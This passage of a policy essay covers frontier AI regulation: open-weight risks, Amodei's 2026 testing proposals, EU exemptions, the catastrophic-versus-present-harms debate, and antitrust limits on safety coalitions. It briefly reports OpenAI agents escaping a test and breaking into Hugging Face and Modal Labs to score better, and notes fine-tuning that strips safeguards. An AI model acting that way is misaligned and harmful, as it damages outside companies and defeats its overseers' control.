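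The comparison changes again once such a model is available. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An American developer that released an equally capable model the next month could reasonably say that its release added almost no risk. This is a strong argument against singling out that developer, but every later developer can make it too. If ten successive releases each made an attack 5 percent more likely than before, each developer could call its own contribution small, yet the attack would be about 63 percent more likely after all ten.

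Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the test. It doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risk, so it can't show whether the model should be released. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and their paper leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take control.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Unforeseen dangers are a bigger problem for open models because release is permanent. If a closed developer learns after a year that its model is good at something dangerous, it can add a filter or switch the model off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in a statement the company published in July 2026 on open weights. The Microsoft letter accepts that release is permanent.

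Someone who downloaded an open-weight model to attack others has no reason to replace it with a safer version. This limits the comparison that advocates of open weights often make with open-source software, where public scrutiny leads to repairs and people who run web servers install security updates to protect themselves.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Even Nvidia acknowledged attempts to weaken safeguards when it launched its alliance for open models, though it added that closed systems face such risks too, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). An experiment that The Batch described in June 2026 supports both points. Researchers fine-tuned three models on the harmless task of turning plot summaries into paragraphs of fiction. Afterwards, all three reproduced large amounts of text from published novels in their original training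 data. GPT-4o, a closed model, had produced little such text beforehand because its safeguards had suppressed the passages without erasing them.

Two of the three were closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so keeping the weights private doesn't by itself prevent this. But OpenAI and Google could screen fine-tuning requests or stop offering fine-tuning, while DeepSeek, which published the weights of the third model, could do neither.

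The experiment was about copyright, and a safeguard against weapons might be harder to undo, particularly if the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data. Amodei himself mentions promising research on modular training, in which developers build a model in separable parts. If modular training works, the most serious objection to open release would be much weaker.

### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

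In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's summary, Amodei (2026) proposes that the US government regulate frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their weights with strong security.

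Amodei doesn't explain in the essay what any of this would mean for a developer that wants to give its weights away, and neither does Anthropic (2026) in the longer framework it published with the essay. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* calls this a conspicuous gap, and argues that protected weights and mandatory testing would together put pressure on open releases. The consultant Eric Miller goes further in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, where he lists restrictions on open source as the first pillar of Amodei's plan. He cites Senate testimony in which Amodei said that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path".

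Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover the ten-person start-up that, Miller also writes, couldn't cope with the rules. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A large company that publishes weights, such as Meta, could easily meet these thresholds, but most universities and young companies wouldn't.

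Amodei answered the wider accusation in the July statement. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through safety testing, and that the tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk. He also disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders, arguing that an attacker with a good enough model might make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it could take years.

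Applying the same test to open and closed models answers the charge that the framework is meant to ban open ones, but a model can still get a different result because it is open. Under the framework, an agency could act against a model that, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. Two models might be equally able to help someone make a biological weapon, and both might be trained to refuse. The closed model may pass if its developer also watches for people trying to get around the refusals. An evaluator would have to assume that somebody will remove the open model's refusals, so it may fail.

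That would reflect a real difference in risk, and it isn't capture merely because it suits Anthropic. But much would depend on the evaluator's assumptions, such as whether removing a safeguard would take an amateur an afternoon or a team of specialists several months. The evaluator would also have to decide whether to count what attackers can already do with Kimi K3. The framework covers risks to which a model would "materially contribute", a phrase open to many interpretations.

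In the July statement, Amodei leaves two of the four duties unexplained. He doesn't say whether the duty to protect weights ends when a developer publishes them, or what an agency should do if a model passes its tests and turns out to be dangerous a year later. In extreme cases, the framework would let the agency require developers to restrict access to models already in use, but an open-weight developer couldn't do that.

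Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. If China did not take part, the tests could stop an American company from publishing a model while a Chinese equivalent remained free to download. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concern about cyber attacks credible, but expects that restricting access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

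### The EU's exemptions

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but open-source providers are exempt if they meet certain conditions. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that lacks any of those rights doesn't qualify, so a developer that allowed research but forbade commercial use would presumably lose the exemption. A developer that made money from the model would also lose it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

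The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of these models, including open-source providers, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the computing at which the EU flags a model, so a successor trained with four times as much as V3 would exceed the threshold.

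So the exemption spares open-weight developers some paperwork they could have managed, but leaves in place the duties they can't fulfil. The Code of Practice partly fixes this by ending the duty to secure a model's weights once they are published.

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training computation may count as a provider, with a provider's duties. For V3 that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. This threshold makes sense for a company that substantially rebuilds a model. But removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so a person who did only that would probably stay below the threshold.

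### Exclusion by design and by drafting

Each of the four duties has a version that rules out open release and a version that open-weight developers can meet.

| Duty | Rules out open release | Allows open release |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Protect them for as long as the model is in use | Protect them until publication |
| Monitoring | The developer monitors all use | Whoever runs the model for customers monitors their use |
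| Withdrawal | The developer must be able to end all use | The developer ends its own service and asks hosts to remove copies |
| Modification | The developer answers for every later version | The developer tests how easily safeguards come off; those who modify the model answer for the result |

Milder wording of the rule on securing weights would not make the public less safe, because weights that anyone can download cannot be stolen. A law that shuts out open developers through such a rule does so only because of how it is worded, and a legislature that refused to correct the wording after hearing the objection would deserve suspicion. Rules on reporting unauthorised modification need a similar correction.

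A duty to withdraw a model loses most of its purpose if it covers only the copies the developer controls. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. After open-source developers objected, its sponsor limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The change made open release possible, but the shutdown would no longer have reached copies held by others. A duty to be able to end all use of a model, monitor all use, or prevent every harmful modification inherently rules out open release.

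Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act imposes such a duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state AI bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed. If legislators do want the power to have models withdrawn, they could limit it to models that show dangerous capabilities when tested without safeguards and that add substantially to what people can already download. Most open-weight developers could then keep publishing, and the few that couldn't would know why before release.

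## Catastrophic risk and present harms

Small developers and open-source advocates object to the requirements that frontier AI rules would place on them. Many AI ethics researchers argue that the rules address the wrong dangers. They want governments to deal first with present harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and copyright infringement.

The complaint is older than any frontier coalition. Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems. Since 2023, critics have worried more that companies are distracting lawmakers.

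Their case against the coalitions has four parts:

1. Coalitions of leading developers choose which risks count as "safety".
2. They choose speculative or distant ones.
3. Public attention and new rules follow that choice.
4. Harms that the members would have to answer for go unregulated.

### The critics in their own words

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate labs publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They want regulators to look at harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They also object that AI developers take the work of writers and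 artists without paying, and that poorly paid contractors label disturbing material so that users don't have to see it.

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, had taken a similar position in March 2023, when more than 2,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI research. The letter cited a 2021 paper she had written with Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four replied that the harms from AI "are real and present" and result from how people and corporations use automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media (Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause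 that cited their research*). Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The pause letter doesn't fit well with the claim that companies direct the debate, because a pause would have stopped the leading developers from training better models. Gebru and Émile Torres offer a broader explanation for why people inside and outside the companies worry about the far future. Their work, which Bender (2026) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. In their account, suffering today is immaterial according to these ideologies when compared with a future containing vast numbers of simulated people. This may explain why some people became interested in catastrophic risk, but the risk could be real regardless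 of why they became interested.

Ryan-Mosely reported that Elon Musk's talk of "civilizational risks" drew much of the early coverage of the US Senate's first AI Insight Forum in 2023, which Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also attended. Bender describes a 2022 study in which Raji and colleagues found that most work on AI, including proposed regulation, assumes that the systems do what their sellers claim. Their review of documented failures found systems that attempted impossible tasks, were badly engineered, or broke down in ordinary use. Grand claims about AI can therefore also mislead lawmakers, who may prepare for systems that are too capable and forget to ask whether the software used to screen benefit claims works at all.

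Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told leaders at the British AI Safety Summit that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). She asked whose safety the summit was about, and what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on jobs and privacy. Her colleague Sarah Myers West said that people like OpenAI's Sam Altman "position accountability right out into the future" (AI Now Institute, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*).

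### What the Forum chose to work on

The Frontier Model Forum's own record supports the claim that coalitions choose which risks count. In August 2024 the Forum said it had launched workstreams on specific threats because of "their importance to public safety". None of its five current workstreams covers discrimination, copyright or working conditions.

The Frontier Model Forum's publications follow the same pattern. Of the 18 issue briefs it had published by the end of July 2026, seven mention biological or cyber risks in their titles, and none mentions discrimination, privacy, labour or copyright. Bender and Hanna complain of hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English. The Forum does have a brief on testing models in several languages, but its title limits it to cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another brief covers adversarial distillation,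 which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. Distillation can be a safety problem, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it is also a commercial problem for the Forum's members. The Forum has published no corresponding brief on training models with other people's books and pictures.

The Forum's members pay more attention to discrimination in their own work. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical documents from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on different risks. The documents covered seven families of AI models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern throughout. Weapons and cyber attacks gained attention in the last two years of that period, while the companies largely neglected addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through relying on them.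 Academic research had a similar gap. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition and mental health.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies work on discrimination partly because the law already requires it. If so, regulation influences what companies count as safety at least as much as companies' ideas of safety influence regulation. But the study's keyword search shows only that a document mentions a subject, not whether the company did anything useful about it. The study also leaves out socioeconomic and environmental harms, so it can't be used to answer the complaints about unpaid artists and underpaid data workers.

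### How speculative the risks are

Catastrophic risk includes dangers less extreme than human extinction, though the critics often treat the two as the same thing. The chief executives of several leading developers warned of extinction in a joint statement in May 2023, but the Forum's five workstreams are mostly about less extreme dangers, such as a criminal using a model to break into computers. None of the workstreams is named after loss of control over AI, although a January 2026 brief discusses whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

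AI systems have already carried out cyber attacks. Some of the software flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

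These break-ins happened during a test, whereas the critics usually describe harms from ordinary use. But the break-ins have already harmed outsiders, and an identifiable company was responsible. They also undermine a premise of Bender and Hanna's essay, which compares chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls and calls machines going rogue a fantasy. A mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed virus is still a danger inferred from tests, and extinction is even further from anything that has happened.

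Some critics see even the recent warnings as public relations. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing frontier development, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a response calling such talk a way to "manufacture public trust". Anthropic could benefit from looking responsible, but the danger is real, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into two companies.

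The incidents do support the critics' case on accountability, though. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by the institute, said that the issues had moved "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks" and that voluntary company reports had proven insufficient. He called for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate. In 2023, Kak made much the same argument about voluntary testing.

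### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can work sincerely on safety and still use that work to delay regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how this might happen, using a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software. Some technologies help companies avoid an existing law, for example by encrypting data so that it arguably no longer counts as personal. Others help to change the law or stop a new one. Yew and Judge compare the second kind to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in advance to leave the main fire no fuel.

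Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. As they describe it, the argument goes round in a circle:

- A company promises that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, it will add certain safeguards.
- It presents its tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has reached that level.
- It also says that the science of testing is too young for lawmakers to write detailed rules.
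- It funds more research, which makes the tests, and therefore the voluntary promises, look more credible.

Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 about California's SB 1047 that the "nascency" of this science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge also cite the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders helped pay for and whose first grants went partly to research on evaluating models. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models in cooperation with the companies, often doesn't publish its results. Government testing may therefore reassure the public while giving it little information.

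Yew and Judge make a related argument about alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Companies advertise methods in which one AI model supervises another with little human involvement. Yew and Judge think this can hide the people who label data and make it harder to establish who is liable when something goes wrong.

Yew and Judge add that they don't consider these techniques necessarily ineffective. They identify a possible effect of the companies' arguments but don't point to a particular bill that failed because legislators accepted them. Even their example from California is mixed, because Amodei later wrote that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. By 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block releases on the basis of tests.

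Immature science is also a better argument against bans than against disclosure rules. An official shouldn't ban a model based only on an unreliable test, but a law can still require the company to publish the result and explain how it ran the test. Yew and Judge's explanation becomes more convincing when a company cites immature science against disclosure rules as well.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

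*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

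Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, the group that read about it should have been less worried about those harms than the control group. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

| Experiment in 2024 | Participants | What people rated about immediate harms | Difference from control group | Clear after correction? |
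|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, US | 3,000 | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May, US and UK | 3,000 | Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| May, US and UK | 3,000 | Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | Just short |
| June, US | 4,800 | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| June, US | 4,800 | Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| June, US | 4,800 | Their impact (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

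The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would appear confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Only the May result on impact points towards distraction, and it disappeared when the researchers asked a larger group the same question. The extinction headlines made participants somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

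Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion from research on campaign messages. Concern about AI rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Talking about extinction is therefore a poor way to distract the public from job losses.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislative committee has limited time, and a day spent on biological weapons can't be spent on hiring software. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of years of news coverage and lobbying. Hoes was more cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic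 Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### What governments did

The legislative agenda depends on who advises ministers, what sponsors think can pass, and where funding goes, so a bill on biased hiring software may never reach a vote even if most voters worry about the problem.

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Britain. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* cites the Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, as a body with a mandate centred on extreme, hypothetical risks. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had about £17 million a year. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias, though they also set up a team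 there to study crimes such as fraud and child abuse.

In the United States, by contrast, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute for 2024 and more than $400 million for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Most of the commission's money has nothing to do with AI, since it also reviews mergers and pursues ordinary scams, but these sums are still hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophic risk had taken over the budget.

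The international AI summits first focused on catastrophic risk and then moved away from it. Kak told the British summit that she hoped to be in "a very different room" in Korea and France. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, investment was more prominent than the critics' concerns, and President Macron promoted French nuclear power for data centres with the phrase "plug, baby, plug". The next summit, the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, included a session on moving beyond purely technical approaches to safety, with activists among the panellists (Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026)).

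California allows a closer comparison because the same legislature and governor dealt with both kinds of risk. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's main bill on catastrophic risk. His office said he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including some on deepfakes and watermarking. In 2025 a State Assembly committee considered both kinds of risk in one hearing. Its briefing paper called the risks of automated decision systems concrete and common, and those of frontier models "speculative and remote", though potentially catastrophic. That autumn Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier models, and vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. But he also signed a law on companion chatbots, which deals with a present harm.

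The critics' prediction fits the veto of SB 7 but not the vetoes of 2024. Business opposition may explain the pattern better. SB 7 would have affected employers throughout the state, while SB 53 affects a handful of developers, which had already adopted much of what it requires.

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk, with rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing and separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The rules on general-purpose models already applied by then. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* blames the proposed delay on enthusiasm for AI, which it says also led to a proposal allowing companies to use sensitive personal data for training. The delay would affect the rules the critics care about most, but fear of catastrophe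 doesn't seem to have caused it.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that concern about existential risk often "eclipsed" present harms in policy fights and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. Yet its account of events in Washington suggests that appeals to innovation and competition did more damage. It praises President Biden's 2023 executive order and a related memo for addressing the government's own use of AI, and both date from the period when talk of existential risk was at its height. President Trump dismantled that policy in the name of innovation and competition with China. Congress passed very little on either kind of risk. Most of the arguments that Birhane and colleagues counted in news reports were also about innovation and competitiveness.

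The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that warnings about existential risk make AI look all-powerful, which encourages investment and the belief that America must keep the technology from China. If that is right, fear of catastrophe helped create the race that later pushed regulation aside. This is plausible for export controls, which officials justify by the danger of the technology, but less so for the repeal of Biden's order, since supporters of the repeal mostly dismissed talk of catastrophe.

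### Narrow bodies and shared rules

The Forum's defenders can reply that a specialised body may keep to a narrow subject, just as a nuclear safety association need not work on wage theft at power stations. The six members also know things about dangerous capabilities that few others do, whereas universities, journalists and civil rights groups can study discrimination without access to unreleased models.

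The critics probably shouldn't want the Forum to add a discrimination workstream, because it would let six companies publish an industry consensus on harms for which they may be liable. Kak wants people without a direct conflict of interest to lead such discussions. Her complaint applies more to governments than to the Forum when they ask a narrow body for advice on AI safety and then treat the subjects it covers as the whole problem.

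The Forum's members also wouldn't have to answer for every harm on the critics' list. Bender cites the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software that a Pennsylvania county uses in its child welfare system. University researchers developed it, and it isn't a frontier model. But several members face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and the suspicion that companies prefer to discuss other people's misconduct is strongest on that issue.

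Another reply is that one rule can reduce both kinds of harm. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, told senators that doomsday risks "should not distract Congress" from current harms. But *Written Statement* (Haven, 2023) also says that the best way to address future risks is to address the harm AI is doing to Americans now. A company that has to document its systems, let in outside auditors and report accidents will be easier to supervise whatever goes wrong.

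This works only if legislators draft the rule broadly, and they often haven't. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system that wrongly denied benefits to 10,000 people, one at a time, would not qualify. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it adds no protection for one who discovers that a hiring model rejects disabled applicants. Protecting that employee too would place little burden on developers and would not weaken protection for an employee worried about biological weapons.

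### Critics who want opposite things

People who doubt existential risk don't all favour the same policy. At the Senate session where Haven asked for enforceable rules, senators also heard from Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) was also sceptical of fears about "God-Like AI". Haven treated those fears as a distraction from regulating AI, but for someone who wants light regulation, doubt about them is a reason to regulate it less.

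The same conflict divides the critics of frontier coalitions. In Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, AI Now calls for bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before and during deployment, limits on the data companies may collect, and strong antitrust enforcement. Many open-source advocates instead want exemptions or fewer rules. Yew and Judge list open release among the techniques companies use against regulation. They cite Google, which asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the AI Alliance, which sought exceptions throughout SB 1047.

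The two groups differed sharply over SB 1047. Although the bill dealt with catastrophic risk, the AI Now Institute, one of the ethics critics, responded to its defeat by criticising the technology industry for fighting "even this narrow regulatory intervention". Many open-source advocates had also fought the bill.

The groups do overlap. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face when she criticised the pause letter, and Birhane signed Mozilla's statement in favour of openness. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), then Mozilla's head of public policy, argued against trusting large companies to regulate themselves. People in both groups also fear that a few companies will control AI.

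They would still have trouble writing a law together. If it required developers to pay for all the copyrighted text they train on, artists and authors would gain. Google and Meta could afford the licences, but a university group planning to give its model away probably couldn't. The rule would address one of the oldest complaints about present harms and also protect the largest developers from some of their cheapest competitors. AI Now proposes enforcing antitrust law at the same time, but an antitrust case can take years, and the university would have to pay for its licences before it began training.

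## Safety agreements between competitors and antitrust law

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, including agreements about safety. AI companies say that fear of lawsuits keeps them from cooperating as closely as safety requires. Several have asked for an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors cooperate in ways the law might otherwise forbid. Critics suspect that the leading developers would use an exemption to run a cartel.

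### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business partnerships, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement between separate parties, so a company that decides alone to delay a product doesn't violate it.

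Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal *per se*, which means a court won't consider whether the competitors had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

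An agreement can benefit the public without benefiting competition. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger lives. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, because its risks fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But a company's lawyers can't count on that. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so if an illegal agreement cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million.

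Antitrust law does little to prevent regulatory capture. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers. Members of a frontier coalition may therefore lobby together for rules that burden their rivals, though antitrust law still limits what they can agree to do without government action.

### Four kinds of cooperation

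**Sharing threat information.** If a developer warned a competitor that criminals had found a way around a model's safeguards, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, because the warning contains no information about prices. The case would be different if the developer also shared the launch date and price of its next model.

The Frontier Model Forum's members are nevertheless cautious. Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation of their models. They had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The difference makes some legal sense, because comparing signs of an attack is an exchange of information, while an agreement among six companies to cut off the same customer may look like a boycott.

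Developers can agree on how to test whether a model helps people make weapons and still compete on everything else. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they tested only models already on the market, and suggests that they may have done so because they feared regulators.

Competitors who write a safety test together may design it to exclude another company. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, considered allowing plastic conduit for electrical wiring in its model code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard, and later argued that they had only tried to influence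 legislation. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused them the immunity that protects lobbying, because the association was not a government, even though governments routinely adopted its code. An AI coalition whose best practices became law would have the same trouble claiming immunity if its members had rigged them.

A company may normally choose its own customers. If Anthropic alone decides who gets a new model, the companies it leaves out have a weak case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The case is much stronger if the chosen customers help decide and vote to keep their rivals out.

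An agreement to train fewer models or release them later is, on its face, an agreement to limit output. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said such limits are ordinarily illegal per se. It applied the rule of reason only because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, and it still ruled against the league. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each of them can build a model without the others.

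The legal risk depends largely on how the companies design the slowdown. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses, and others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself, but companies that sign a contract with each other risk per se treatment. An intermediate version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The features that would make a pause work, such as binding commitments and checks on compliance, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

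### Project Glasswing

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to more than 40 companies that maintain important software and infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. The companies could use the model only to find and repair vulnerabilities, and were to share sensitive information and best practices with one another.

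Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that giving only coalition members early access to Anthropic's model could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Members could secure their products months before their rivals. When the model reached the public, attackers would find Google's browser well defended and a smaller competitor's full of vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike had an advantage over the smaller security firms that Anthropic left out. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members either, and Singh couldn't find out how Anthropic had decided what counted as critical infrastructure.

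Singh says the project "clearly constitutes a concerted action", and the members' promise to share information probably does qualify. Her more serious charge, that the members collectively refused to deal with outsiders, requires evidence that they had a say in who joined. She offers none, and Anthropic seems to have picked the members itself. Google and Amazon had both invested billions in Anthropic, which is a reason to ask how it chose members but doesn't prove that the two companies made the choice.

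The head start was real, but outsiders got some of its benefits. When Google repairs a flaw in Chrome's open-source engine, rival browsers can adopt the repair only if they use the same engine. The smaller security firms had the best grounds for complaint, because CrowdStrike was learning to use a tool they would later need.

The argument for the restriction is that wide release would have helped attackers as well as defenders. A company needs time to write, test and distribute a fix, but an attacker can exploit a flaw the day the model finds it. Just Security adds that wider access would have made distillation easier. Singh is sceptical of such warnings, noting that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as possibly too dangerous and that the large-scale harm it anticipated never came. The comparison is weak because OpenAI was predicting misuse, while Mythos had already found thousands of flaws.

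This defence justifies a small group, but not necessarily the group Anthropic chose. A vetted security firm with 50 employees might be no more likely to leak than a bank with 300,000. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism by publishing its criteria, letting others apply, and setting an end date for the exclusivity.

Access changed quickly. By June 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and the more constrained Fable 5, though that month's export controls interrupted access to both for 18 days. After OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, Anthropic's partners were no longer the only group with restricted access to a frontier model. The open-weight model Kimi K3 followed in July, and Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said its Chinese developer had distilled it from Fable. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four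 to seven months in cyber capability. A head start of that length is valuable to a security company, but it is not a permanent barrier to competition.

### Calls to slow down together

Project Glasswing restricted who could use a finished model. During 2026, several AI leaders proposed building new models more slowly, which is much harder to reconcile with antitrust law.

In June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. The institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A statement called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second,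 companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

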